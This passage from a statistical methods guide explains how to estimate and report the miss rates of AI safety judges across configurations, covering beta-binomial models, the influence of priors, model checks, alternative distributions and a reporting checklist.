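Longjohn and colleagues give an example in which small and large tasks count equally towards one average score. Two language models complete three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A gets exactly half right in each. Model B gets 115 of 200 right in the smallest task and exactly half in the others.

Model B's average is 2.5 points higher than model A's, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small task. Resampling the items gives a 95% interval for A minus B from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. A beta-binomial model with informative priors gives −2.1 to −0.3. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that B is better, which is correct in this simulation.

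The priors largely determine this conclusion. They carry as much weight as about 4,000 observed items per task, centred on 50% correct for A and 52.5% for B. The combined estimate puts B ahead by about 1.3 percentage points. If B had also scored 100 of 200 in the small task, its results would have matched A's in every task, but the estimate would still put B ahead by about 1.2 points and the interval would still exclude zero.

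A safety team could make the same mistake with a judge that has read thousands of common violations but only 200 of a rare kind. A simple check is to replace the observed difference with a tie and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion stays the same, it came from the prior.

Longjohn and colleagues used much weaker priors for a benchmark of 19 image tasks, each with at least 711 items. With these priors, the model's average scores were within about 0.1 points of those from resampling.

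### Why the concentration is hard to estimate

Each configuration provides only one noisy observation of how much miss rates differ. With eight configurations, the maximum-likelihood estimate of s was 7.2 with a standard error of 4.7. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the estimate would take about 80 configurations. Even with 18 baseball players, the Stan case study's 80% interval for s ran from about 25 to more than 200.

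With few groups, the estimated variation between them can be zero. Chung, Gelman and colleagues warn in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (2015) that maximum likelihood often gives such estimates. Suppose miss rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and four judges each read 50 violations. In roughly a third of such tests, the counts would vary no more than expected by chance. The method of moments would then estimate no differences between the judges, pool them completely and give an interval that is too narrow.

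A prior on s avoids this but affects the answer. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) found serious problems with a popular family of supposedly uninformative priors. He recommends making every value of the standard deviation between groups equally likely or, when there are few groups, using a half-t distribution, which favours smaller values. The table applies the equal-likelihood idea and two published priors to the eight configurations. The Bayesian figures are approximate.

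| Prior on s | Typical s | ρ | Mean miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1), from Bowyer and colleagues | 2.3 | 0.30 | 18% |
| Pareto(1, 1.5), from the Stan case study | 2.7 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Every standard deviation equally likely | 5.0 | 0.17 | 14% |
| None (maximum likelihood) | 7.2 | 0.12 | 10% |

The Gamma and Pareto priors favour small values of s, which imply that many configurations miss almost nothing. Seven of the eight configurations missed at least one violation, which is more likely under small s if the mean is higher. The prior for s therefore moves the estimated mean from 14% to 18%, even though it seems to concern only the spread. An analyst with this few configurations should report results under at least two priors. If a decision depends on the prior, the developer needs to test more configurations.

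### Do the data fit the model?

A chi-square test checks whether all the configurations could have the same miss rate. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected misses, each divided by the binomial variance. The total for the eight configurations is 69. If the rates were equal, the total would average about 7 and exceed 14 about 5% of the time. Simulating the total under equal rates is safer when fewer than about five misses per configuration are expected.

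The rates can differ even when the data pass the test. With eight configurations, ten violations each and a ρ of 0.05, the total would average about 10, so the test would usually miss the difference, even though the true standard error would be 20% larger than the binomial one.

To check the beta-binomial model, an analyst can simulate many sets of eight miss counts from the fitted model and compare them with the real set. Under the maximum-likelihood fit, the largest count is 20 or more in about a fifth of the simulated sets, and an average of 1.6 configurations per set have no misses. In the real data, the largest count is 20 and one configuration has no misses, so neither result is unusual under the fitted model.

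This check is lenient because the configuration that missed 20 helped determine the fit. A stricter check fits only the other seven, which have a mean miss rate of 5.7% and an s of about 19. Under that fit, a new configuration has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of missing 20 or more. Seven configurations don't determine s well, though, and if s were 5 the chance would be between 1% and 2%. The result is a reason to investigate the configuration rather than delete it, for example by checking whether it has an unusual threshold or an older model.

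In Messing's safety test, judges and their interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance. Leaving out each judge in turn gave shares between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for the result.

*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) describes formal tests that find each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from all the others. If the model is right, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One test case is a binomial model fitted to beta-binomial data. This error becomes harder to detect as the concentration rises, because the two models converge.

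Leaving out data also helps in choosing between models, as when Simecek and colleagues compared binomial and beta-binomial fits.

### Other shapes for the distribution of miss rates

A logit-normal model is an alternative to the beta in which the log-odds of a miss follow a normal distribution. For the eight configurations, a normal distribution with mean −2.9 and standard deviation 1.45 gives miss rates with the same mean and spread as the beta fitted by moments. The two models give fairly similar results for bad configurations, with about 2% missing more than half of violations under either. They differ for very good configurations, since the beta puts 9% of configurations below a miss rate of 0.1% and the logit-normal puts only 0.3% there.

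The disagreement between the beta and logit-normal curves matters most for the configuration with no misses. Its estimated miss rate rises from 0.8% under the beta to 1.6% under the logit-normal, and its upper limit rises from 3.3% to 4.3%. Fifty violations per configuration are too few to show which curve is right, so the difference is a fair measure of how much the estimate depends on that choice.

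In the Stan case study, the logit-normal model predicted the rest of the baseball season slightly better than the beta model. It also pulled the players' averages closer together, to between 24% and 29%, compared with 22% to 32% under the beta model. But the two models had different priors on the spread, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

Neither model fits well when judges fall into a good group and a bad group. Suppose ten of 20 configurations miss 2% of violations and the other ten miss 40%. A single beta with the same mean and spread would predict that about 35% of configurations have miss rates between 10% and 30%, when none do. A mixture of two betas can describe both groups.

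Tironi and colleagues choose the number of betas with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, though they acknowledge it may not be the best choice. With eight configurations, a second beta adds three parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.1 to be selected. Treating the configuration that missed 20 violations as a separate group raises it by only a little over 1, so the criterion selects a single beta. However, one unusual configuration is too little evidence to rule out a second group.

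If the developer knows why some configurations are worse, adding that difference as a covariate or reporting the two groups separately is more useful than fitting a mixture. With a mixture, an operator cannot tell which group a new configuration will belong to in advance.

### What to report with a miss rate

A report of a miss rate should state:

- **The judge.** Give the model version, prompt, threshold and policy of every configuration tested, and explain how the developer chose them.
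- **The target.** Say whether the rate is for one configuration, the average of a class or a new configuration. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents.
- **The counts.** Give the misses and violations for each configuration, along with the false alarms and acceptable items.
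- **The violations.** Explain where they came from, who labelled them, whether the judge's own verdicts affected which ones people saw, and which items are related or shared between judges.
- **The interval.** Say which sources of uncertainty it covers, and give the estimate of ρ or s and any priors. If the miss rate is used to correct a violation rate, the interval should include uncertainty from both the labelled set and the larger one, as Lee and colleagues recommend.
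- **The checks.** Report whether the result changes under another prior, another curve or the removal of one configuration. If the developer applies the rates to a different AI model's outputs, Fiedler recommends also measuring how much the judge's accuracy differs between the two models.
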